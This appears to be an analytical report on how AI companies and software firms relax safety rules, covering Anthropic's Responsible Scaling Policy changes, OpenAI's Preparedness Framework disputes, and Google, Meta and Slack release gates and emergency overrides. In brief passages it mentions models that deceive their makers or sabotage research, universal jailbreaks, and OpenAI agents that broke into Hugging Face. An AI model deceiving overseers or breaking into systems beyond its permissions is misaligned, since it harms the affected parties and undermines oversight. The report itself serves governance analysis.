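On 14 May Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which protects model weights from theft. The old version excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for a foreign government. The new one excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, so the company no longer had to protect the weights against either group.

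Anthropic argues in the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that the biological threat comes from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It considers them more likely to get one through a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats the safeguards for everyone, than through theft. It also argues that employees add little to the risk because few of them could steal the weights.

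This argument holds if a thief keeps the model private or sells it to one buyer. It is weaker if the thief publishes the weights, because anyone could then use the model without safeguards and Anthropic could not withdraw it. Anthropic also narrowed the standard only eight days before it first had to meet it.

### Version 3.0 and the end of the pledge

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opened by describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" those recommendations on its own.

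| Subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate safeguards | pause training or deployment | no general promise to pause |
| Careless rivals | start from strong safeguards and possibly lower them | start from weaker safeguards and raise them if rivals do, or if Anthropic has a clear lead |
| Theft by governments | protection required at higher levels | protection recommended for the industry |
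| AI that does AI research | a written case that risks are acceptable, once a model can replace an entry-level researcher | a "strong argument" recommended for the industry, at a much higher threshold |

The change in the second row may matter most. Under the old policy, Anthropic needed evidence that a rival was careless before it could relax its own rules. Under the new one, it must delay a highly capable model only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or strong evidence that every competitor that will has contained the risk. Companies rarely know that much about their rivals, so the new policy will usually not require a delay, whereas the old one would usually have kept the rules in place.

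Anthropic kept some safeguards and added others. Its ASL-3 protections remain in place whatever its rivals do. It began publishing a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets public but non-binding goals, and Risk Reports every three to six months. If a decision to go ahead depends heavily on rivals' models being dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors, must both approve the Risk Report.

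### Why Anthropic dropped it, and what critics replied

The main reason was competition. Anthropic argues that if careful companies pause while others continue, the least careful will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research.

Suppose that going ahead with weak safeguards would add 1 percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe. Pausing could also add risk, by letting a careless rival take the lead. If it added 2 points, pausing would make the world less safe, but if it added only half a point, pausing would be the safer choice. Nobody can measure these risks well, and the company estimating them would lose a great deal of money by pausing.

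Williams and Freund agree that the competition problem is real, but they argue that a pause could still do some good. It would show that Anthropic took the risk seriously, which could persuade governments or other companies to act. Disclosing a high risk in a Risk Report and then justifying the release would not have the same effect. They add that Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation if only collective action can solve the problem.

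Anthropic's second reason was that its thresholds had proved ambiguous. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) explains that its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't show that the risk is low, but passing them isn't enough to show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to settle the question, but the results were unclear, and such studies take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they finish.

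This is a good reason to doubt that a crossed threshold will persuade governments to act, but a weaker reason for Anthropic to drop its own gate, because it had already dealt with ambiguous results by adding the safeguards as a precaution.

The third reason was that a company acting alone might be unable to meet the later requirements. The research institute RAND had concluded that meeting its highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable government hackers, was "currently not possible". Anthropic had hoped that governments would help by the time such standards were needed, but US politics had turned against regulation. Anthropic considered defining the later levels so that it could easily comply, but decided that this would undermine the policy's purpose.

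The threat of a pause could also distort the tests. If declaring that a model has crossed a threshold would stop the company's work for years, everyone involved has a reason to conclude that it hasn't. Williams and Freund find this argument persuasive. They think Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, kept the promise and used the exception, or dropped the promise openly. They prefer the last option.

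In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi also objected that many people had relied on the pledge when making important decisions. The text had always included the exception, but Williams and Freund say that Anthropic gave the impression that the pledge was binding and failed to correct it. They also fear that other companies, many of which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, will weaken theirs without adding similar reports.

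The replacements depend largely on Anthropic judging itself. One Roadmap goal was to build an internal method that could find jailbreaks at least as well as the company's bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it met this goal on 6 October 2026, nearly three months early. The goal was useful and had a fairly clear measure of success, but missing it would not have stopped a release.

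Anthropic was right to admit, before it had to break the pledge, that it might not keep it. But it could have replaced the pledge with a narrower one it could keep. Williams and Freund suggest a minimum budget for the Roadmap's goals, or a rule that the board must approve any model above a certain capability level, neither of which would depend on what rivals do.

### A threshold that kept moving

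Anthropic says it made the changes in version 3.0 before the hardest requirements applied. That is true of the requirements for protection against governments, but less clearly true of those for AI research. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI research threshold. It added that ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to argue in writing that it had dealt with the risks of a misaligned model. Version 3.0 removed both the threshold and that requirement.

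Anthropic had partly prepared a substitute. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every clearly more capable model, and it published the one for Opus 4.6 the day it announced the model. The analysis therefore continued after the rule requiring it was gone.

The new threshold is met if AI can replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research doubles the pace of AI progress. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that AI could be responsible for half of all progress without meeting the second condition. For example, if progress would have halved without AI tools, and the tools only kept it at its old pace, the condition would not be met.

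Anthropic reasons that the danger is runaway acceleration, and that a steady pace is not a sign of it. That is defensible, but this threshold also triggers the external review of heavily redacted Risk Reports and Anthropic's promises about delaying when it is in the lead, so a narrower definition postpones those safeguards too.

Other revisions in 2026 were stricter. In April Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request an outside review and approve the reviewers. The July version requires Anthropic to disclose that it has made redactions, but guarantees the unredacted report to only 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance.

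### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main thresholds, High and Critical, for dangerous abilities such as hacking. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that lets it adjust its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has produced a High or Critical system without comparable ones. It may do so only if it:

- concludes that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
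- publicly acknowledges the adjustment
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to support that claim

These conditions are better than Anthropic's old exception in one way, because a rival must have already built the system, rather than being about to build it. The public acknowledgement also makes an adjustment resemble a waiver, because it leaves a record that outsiders can find.

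The last condition offers less protection than it seems to, because OpenAI could remove most of its safeguards and still be more protective than a rival that has almost none. The main constraint would then be the limit on overall risk, and OpenAI assesses that risk itself. Several companies could also use the same reasoning one after another, each adding a risk that looks small compared with what the others have already added.

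### Did GPT-5.3-Codex meet the framework?

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. As a precaution, it treated the model as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then accused OpenAI of releasing it without safeguards that the framework required. That month, Fortune reported the accusation and OpenAI's denial.

The disputed safeguards protect against a misaligned model, for example one that deceives its makers or sabotages their research. The Midas Project reads OpenAI's rules as requiring them for any model rated High in cybersecurity, while OpenAI reads the rules as requiring them only if the model also has long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and said its tests had not shown such autonomy.

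OpenAI's reading has a sensible purpose, since a model that can't work alone for long has fewer chances to carry out complicated sabotage. But OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on indirect measures. It therefore used two standards of proof for the same release. It rated the model High because it could not rule out dangerous hacking skills, but it left out the extra safeguards because it had not found enough autonomy. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, did not think the text was ambiguous and objected that OpenAI had not updated it before the release.

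The question had legal consequences because a California law, SB 53, requires large AI developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. The law also lets them change a framework if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. OpenAI could have amended the unclear sentence before launch and avoided most of the dispute. The law thus makes it much safer for a company to amend its own rule than to break it, which encourages honesty but does little to stop a company from weakening the rule.

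### Tighter rules in late 2026

After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI made its rules stricter. In August it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, which The Next Web linked to GPT-6 Astra nearing the Critical threshold for hacking. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes two safety reviews that a model must now pass, one before it moves from isolated research to use by employees and another before it reaches the public. OpenAI also trains its most capable models without live internet access and requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

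OpenAI's approval rule is looser than the rest. The company's internal Safety Advisory Group and a board committee "may" review or oversee these decisions, but the rule does not specify who must agree before a model proceeds.

Anthropic went further on 30 November, when it paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed the early training of its next model by six weeks, to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It also introduced a 14-day wait before staff can use a newly trained model to research future ones. The pause came at an expensive time, only 11 days after Anthropic had sold shares to the public.

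This weakens the claim that Anthropic would never slow down without the old pledge. The pledge may still have been necessary, because a company that pauses only when it sees fit can refuse when outsiders would most want it to pause. The 14-day wait is also short, given that some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities reportedly took two months to surface.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues that companies must slow AI development enough to build it safely, though he still considers stopping it infeasible and undesirable. He proposes laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and limits on the speed of development. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replies that even Anthropic's best practices are "woefully inadequate", so encouraging rivals to match them is a poor justification for racing.

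### Learning or erosion?

The number of revisions is not very informative, because a rule that never changes is a bad sign in a field that moves this fast. It is more useful to ask who approved the change, whether the company published its reasons, whether the change came before the old rule would have stopped anything, and whether another safeguard replaced the old one.

Anthropic does well on the first two tests. Its board must approve every amendment after consulting the Trust, and the change log gives reasons for most of them. The log also links marked-up comparisons for several minor versions, but not for 3.0, where readers most needed one. But both the harmless and the worrying changes passed these tests, so timing and replacement distinguish them better.

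| Change that loosened a rule | Timing | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's longer test interval, October 2024 | after a missed deadline | more thorough tests |
| Anthropic's narrower security standard, May 2025 | eight days before it first applied | none |
| Anthropic's dropped pledge, February 2026 | before the highest levels applied, but as a model neared the AI research threshold | Risk Reports and non-binding goals |
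| OpenAI's clause on rivals, April 2025 | before OpenAI had rated a released model High | conditions on its use |
| OpenAI's reading of its framework, February 2026 | during the release it affected | none beyond the existing tests |

The longer interval looks mostly like learning, if the tests did improve. The narrower security standard looks more like erosion, although Anthropic may be right that insiders add little risk. The dropped pledge is a mixture of both. Anthropic explained the change openly and replaced some of what it removed with reports and goals, but these cannot stop a release. OpenAI wrote its clause in advance, and the clause won't really be tested unless OpenAI uses it.

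OpenAI's reading of its framework is the worst of these cases. OpenAI did not amend the rule, so the company that wanted to release the model decided what the rule meant. OpenAI says its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the finding on autonomy, but that group is part of the company.

Both companies published reasons for the stricter rules of late 2026, which add safeguards. OpenAI acted after a serious incident, while Anthropic described its training delay as a precaution. The rules are weaker on approval, because a company may not need anyone's permission to end a practice it announced in a post or an essay. Amodei calls Anthropic's measures first steps that he hopes to formalise. *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in October the company planned a policy framework on the pace of development for January. That framework would be a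 proposal for public policy, so dropping the 14-day wait would require an amendment only if Anthropic also wrote the wait into its own rules.

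## Google, Meta and Slack: keeping exceptions rare

Anthropic and OpenAI largely decide for themselves when to relax a safety rule, without an agreed numerical limit. Google partly relies on such a limit for ordinary software. Its engineers agree in advance how much failure a service's users can tolerate, and a team that exceeds that limit generally has to stop releasing new features.

### Google's error budget

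The people responsible for a service first set a reliability target. If the target is 99.9%, the service may fail 0.1% of the time, and this allowance is its error budget. Over 30 days it comes to:

0.001 × 30 × 24 × 60 = 43.2 minutes

A target of 99.99% would leave only 4.3 minutes. Teams can count failed requests instead of minutes. In *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018), a service with a 99.9% target that receives a million requests in four weeks may fail 1,000 of them.

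A partial failure uses less of the error budget than a total one of the same length. In Datadog's *Solving Reliability Fears With Service Level Objectives* (2018), a talk by two Google engineers, a faulty release reaches half of a service's servers and uses as much of the budget as a 30-minute total outage. The team then lengthens its canary stage and catches the next faulty release at 20% of the servers, which uses 12 minutes. With about one minute left, the team pauses feature releases until the first failure drops out of the 30-day window. These figures imply that each fault lasted an hour, so catching the second at 20% instead of 50% saved 18 minutes of the budget. The budget therefore gives developers a selfish reason to keep their staged rollout.

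Ben Treynor Sloss, who founded reliability engineering at Google, describes another advantage of error budgets in Murphy's interview with him, *In Conversation*. Developers know much more than reliability engineers about how well they tested a feature. With an error budget, the reliability engineers don't have to guess, because they only measure the result. Teams that share a service also police one another, since one team's badly tested feature can use up the budget and block another team's launch. A freeze can also begin without anyone having to prove that the next release is dangerous.

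### When the budget runs out

Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* gives a strict version of the rule, in which the service freezes all changes, except urgent security fixes and repairs to whatever caused the errors, until it has earned back some budget or the month ends. Thurgood's example policy exempts security fixes and fixes for "P0" problems, which are so urgent that staff drop everything else. Treynor Sloss told Murphy that such freezes happen very rarely.

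*Applying the Escalation Policy* (Tipton and Bramley, 2018), by other Google engineers, works through a looser example policy, which stops releases only if a service has spent its 30-day budget and nobody has found the cause. Suppose half of a service's requests fail for an hour because of a bad release elsewhere, which engineers quickly find and reverse. The outage uses about 70% of the month's budget and, together with ordinary background errors, puts the service over budget. Releases can continue if the engineers judge that the problem is rare or that they have dealt with it.

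A slower failure has a different result under the same policy. If a service is allowed to fail 0.1% of requests but fails 0.15%, and nobody can work out why, it uses up its 30-day error budget in 20 days and feature releases stop. After 60 days it has used up its 90-day budget, and the reliability engineers ask senior executives for more staff to work on the problem.

The looser rule makes sense when engineers have fixed the cause, since delaying unrelated features would then do little good. But it brings back some of the judgement that the budget was supposed to remove, because a team that wants to launch has a reason to decide that the last outage was a rare event.

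The way a team counts the 30 days can also weaken the freeze. If the budget resets each calendar month, a team that overspends on the 1st waits a month, while one that overspends on the 28th may not have to wait at all. Hilton, Warner and Bramley (2018), in *Good housekeeping for error budgets*, recommend a rolling window so that the length of the freeze doesn't depend on the date.

Freezes also create risks. If developers keep writing features during a freeze, the changes pile up and reach users together when it ends. Hilton and colleagues report that when Google freezes a service over an event such as Black Friday, it expects an unusual number of failures in the following week. They advise teams to work on reliability during a freeze instead of writing features. A milder alternative is to keep releasing but spend more time on reliability, for example 50% instead of 5%.

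### Who can grant more

In Thurgood's policy, the chief technology officer settles disputes about how much budget a team has spent and what it must do. Senior leaders can also loosen the reliability target. Thorne (2018) argues in *Getting Started with SRE* that the technology and finance chiefs may reasonably decide that meeting a target costs too much and accept a less reliable service.

Dave Rensin, another Google engineer, takes a stricter view in *Learn How to Apply SRE Outside of Engineering with Dave Rensin*. He says that users' needs should determine the target, and that lowering it to what the company can manage discourages good engineering. If users need 99.9% and the system can reach only 99%, he would keep the target and admit the gap. His approach seems better for keeping exceptions visible. Once the target is lowered, the records no longer show that the service exceeded its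 error budget, much as amending a safety policy leaves no waivers to count. Thorne is still right, though, that some targets are too high.

Hilton and colleagues suggest a "silver bullet" that lets product managers override a freeze to release one critical feature. They would make it burdensome to use and limit how often anyone can use it. Each use would count as a failure and require a postmortem. But they offer this as advice to other companies and don't specify a limit, so it is not evidence that Google itself rations exceptions.

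Very large outages need a different kind of exception. At Rensin's talk in 2019, an audience member asked about a recent Google Cloud outage that he thought had used about 50 times the service's error budget, which would imply a freeze of more than four years. Rensin replied that Google would probably not impose one. In such cases, he said, it effectively declares bankruptcy, writing off the debt and investigating why the system was so fragile. A four-year freeze would be absurd, but waiving it removes the automatic penalty for the worst failures. Something else has to replace that penalty, such as repairs the team must finish before launching anything new.

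### Emergency deployments at Google

Google handles urgent repairs separately from these business exceptions. According to Google's May 2024 description of its system, the software that starts programs on its servers checks where the code came from. By default, it accepts only code and settings that staff have submitted to the shared repository, which generally means a second engineer has reviewed them.

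In an emergency, a developer can override this check by giving a written justification, without waiting for a committee. The system records the reason and a snapshot of the code, and notifies both the central security team and the team that owns the service. The override also works if the checking system fails and starts blocking every deployment.

A separate process checks at least once a day whether running programs comply with the current rules. If an emergency version is still running, the process notifies the service's owners. The notification helps stop a temporary repair from becoming permanent, but it is weaker than an expiry date because the owners can ignore it.

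Google also allows standing exemptions. In rare cases, a service with an approved reason can opt out of the check before deployment or turn the whole system off. A count of emergency overrides would not include these exemptions.

Google sells a version of this system to its cloud customers. Google Cloud's *Defense Evasion* describes how the security software reports a customer's use of the emergency route as a possible threat for staff to review. This is a sensible default because an attacker who has stolen an engineer's account could also try to use that route.

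### Meta's alternative to freezing everything

A code freeze applies equally to a corrected spelling mistake and a rewritten payment system. Meta used to freeze most code changes during sensitive periods, but it now scores each change for risk and holds back the riskiest. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company trained models on past changes, some of which had caused serious incidents. The basic model is a logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a serious incident from measurable features of a change. Newer versions use language models that take the change itself as input.

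Meta can set the threshold according to how much risk it will accept. The percentages below for the language models follow from the paper's comparison with the basic model.

| Setting | Changes held back | Incident-causing changes caught by the basic model | Caught by the language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekend | riskiest 5% | 18.7% | about 26% |
| Medium | riskiest 10% | 27.9% | about 42% |
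| High | riskiest 50% | 84.6% | about 89% |

Holding back a random 5% of changes would catch about 5% of the harmful ones. At the weekend setting, the language models catch roughly five times as many. This is far better than ING's score, since changes that received a high rating were only about 1.7 times as likely as average to lead to an incident.

The model still makes many mistakes. Suppose that 1 change in 1,000 would cause a serious incident (an invented rate), so 10,000 changes would include 10 harmful ones. The medium setting would hold back 1,000 changes, including about four of the harmful ones, and let the other six through. Engineers who see about 250 held changes for every harmful one may start to treat the score as a nuisance.

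Holding a change back also doesn't find the fault in it. If an engineer waits until Monday to release the same code, the incident happens then instead. Waiting can still help because more people are at work to fix the problem, but the score prevents the incident only if it leads to better testing or a closer review. The calculation also assumes that code changes cause all the incidents, so a bad data file like CrowdStrike's would need a separate check.

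In *Diff Risk Score* (2025), Meta reports that during a major event in 2024 its engineers released more than 10,000 changes that a freeze would previously have blocked. By the company's own assessment, these had minimal impact on its live services. A simple count of incidents during the event would make Meta's approach look worse than it was, because a freeze would only have postponed some of those failures.

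### Slack's deploy safety programme

Slack, the workplace messaging company, worked on finding and undoing bad releases quickly. In mid-2023, its own changes triggered 73% of the incidents that affected customers, according to *Deploy Safety*, an October 2025 post on its engineering blog. That share is not unusual, since changes cause roughly 70% of outages according to Thurgood's example policy.

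Customers had told Slack that they treated a short interruption as a blip but found it much more disruptive after about 10 minutes. The company therefore set these goals for its most important services:

- detect and repair a bad release within 10 minutes when the process is automatic, or 20 minutes when staff do it by hand
- detect it before it reaches 10% of the servers
- keep up the pace of development

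A fault that affects 10% of users for 10 minutes is equivalent to one minute of total outage. A service with a 99.9% target could have 43 such faults in a month and still meet the target. A fault that affects everyone for half an hour would use most of the downtime the target allows for the month.

Slack began with the main server software behind its app, which was the largest source of trouble. Engineers first built automatic alerts and let staff roll back releases by hand, then added automatic rollbacks in April 2024. They later extended the approach to other systems. According to InfoQ (2026), Slack now also sends server configuration changes through test environments and then to one part of the live service before the rest.

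Slack measured the result by the total hours of customer impact from serious and some medium-severity incidents triggered by its changes. By January 2025, that total had fallen 90% from its peak.

The 90% probably overstates the effect. The peak came between February and April 2024, after the programme had started, and an unusually bad quarter is likely to be followed by a better one anyway. If a typical earlier quarter had half as many hours of impact as the peak, the reduction would be 80%. Slack also improved in the first quarter, before it had deployed anything, which could mean that engineers became more careful or that the figure varies a lot. Staff also had to decide which medium incidents to include. The large improvement after automatic rollbacks is still encouraging, particularly because Slack had a plausible mechanism for it.

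Under stress, Slack's engineers avoided new rollback tools they didn't know well, even when those tools were the recommended method, so the company trained them repeatedly and encouraged them to use the tools often. An engineer who can restore the last working version in a few minutes has less reason to bypass the deployment gates by writing an untested fix on the live system.

### What an emergency release should require

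Suppose the delivery-charge code at the online shop starts failing on a Saturday night, and restoring the old version doesn't help. An engineer needs to release a repair that hasn't gone through the canary. She should first write down the reason, such as "customers with more than 20 items cannot pay", and why she can't use the normal route. The Ministry of Justice's *Break Glass Process*, a British government procedure for emergency access, asks for both, as well as the business risk. A specific reason is easier to check later than "urgent fix", which could describe almost any release.

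Her permission should cover only this repair to this service, and it should expire after a few hours. Otherwise she, or someone who steals her account, could use it for something else next month. With an expiry time, someone also has to ask for an extension if the emergency continues. The waiver for the shuttle's booster joint had no expiry date and stayed in force for almost three years.

On Monday, a colleague should review what changed in the release and whether the normal route could have handled it. A review that checks only whether someone filled in the form would soon become a formality. If three emergencies in a month have the same cause, the best fix may be to make the normal route faster.

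The repair then has to go through the normal pipeline, with a deadline of perhaps seven days. If an emergency repair exists only on the live servers, the next ordinary release will remove it and bring the fault back. While it stays there, customers are using code that nobody has properly tested. The company should count a missed deadline as a new exception, with an owner and a reason, so that it isn't forgotten among old tickets.

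### Counting exceptions

A company can track its emergency releases in much the same way as its outages. Suppose that it normally makes 20 a month and that they happen independently at a steady average rate. The number in a month then follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean:

√20 ≈ 4.5

If emergency releases average 20 a month with a standard deviation of about 4.5, a month with 35 is about 3.4 standard deviations above average. The probability of 35 or more by chance is about 1 in 670, so someone should find out what has changed.

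However, emergency releases are often not independent, because one outage can need several repairs. If the 20 releases come from five incidents that need four each, the standard deviation is 4 × √5, or about 9. A month with 35 releases would then be only 1.7 standard deviations above normal, which is much less surprising. It is better to count the incidents that led to a bypass as well as the releases.

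The company should also compare the count with its total number of releases. If AI tools double the total, 40 emergency releases may be the same rate as 20 were before. The increase still matters because more code is reaching users without the normal checks, but the unchanged rate suggests a different cause.

Slow growth is harder to notice. If emergency releases rise by 5% a month, they go from 20 to about 36 in a year, and no month looks unusual next to the one before. A company that keeps updating its baseline to match will never raise an alarm. It should compare each month with a fixed baseline and require someone to justify any change to it, since otherwise the alarm can become a formality like the gate.

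The count measures how often people go around the gate, but not whether the gate works. A team can test how well it detects faults by planting known ones, as in code review, but needs many of them for a precise estimate. If the gate flags 16 out of 20 planted faults, its estimated detection rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 94%. If it flags 80 out of 100, the interval narrows to about 71% to 87%. A small test can therefore reveal that a gate has almost stopped working, but not that it has become modestly worse.

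Planted faults can also show whether flagged changes are stopped, if staff check whether someone approves them anyway. They may also help reviewers stay alert, because people miss more faults when faults are rare. But engineers can plant only the kinds of fault they have thought of, and these are probably easier to catch than the ones that cause the next outage, so the results probably overstate how well reviewers catch real faults. They will overstate it more if reviewers learn to recognise the planted ones. Using faults from past incidents, with the details changed, would make the test more realistic.

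### Won't this slow down repairs?

The main objection to making exceptions burdensome is that someone may hesitate while customers are suffering. An engineer who expects a long form and an unpleasant meeting might spend 20 minutes looking for a permitted route when the emergency one would take five.

The Ministry of Justice warns that verifying and approving an access request can take days, weeks or even months. That delay may be acceptable when a system's owner is on holiday and a colleague needs access, but such a slow process would be useless during an outage. This is a good argument against putting the work before the release. The ministry's partial solution is to agree beforehand who can authorise access, which can speed things up in an emergency. Google instead asks the engineer for a short reason at the time and leaves the rest until later, which takes perhaps a minute of the engineer's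 time before the release.

Emergency repairs and business exceptions should also follow different rules. A product manager who wants to launch a feature during a freeze can plan ahead, so a quota and a postmortem are reasonable. A quota on emergency repairs would be dangerous, because the third real emergency in a month is as urgent as the first. It might also encourage people to use up their quota on minor problems before it resets.

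Hidden bypasses are a harder problem. People could label a feature as a security fix, or change a live system by hand without telling anyone. Rensin argues that people who fear blame conceal what others need to learn, and that impossible targets lead staff to lie. If managers criticise every engineer who uses the emergency route, the number of recorded bypasses may fall while the real number rises. Treating each silver bullet as a failure is compatible with this advice only if people use the postmortem to find out why the company needed the exception, not who was at fault.

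A company can trust a fall in recorded exceptions only if it can check the count against evidence that staff don't report themselves. Google's daily comparison of running programs with its rules provides some of this evidence, because it examines the software directly. A smaller company could compare the code and settings on its live servers with the versions its pipeline released, then look for an emergency record to explain each difference. A difference without a record would reveal a hidden bypass. A release mislabelled as a security fix would still match its record, so someone also has to read a sample of releases with that label to check whether they fixed a security problem.
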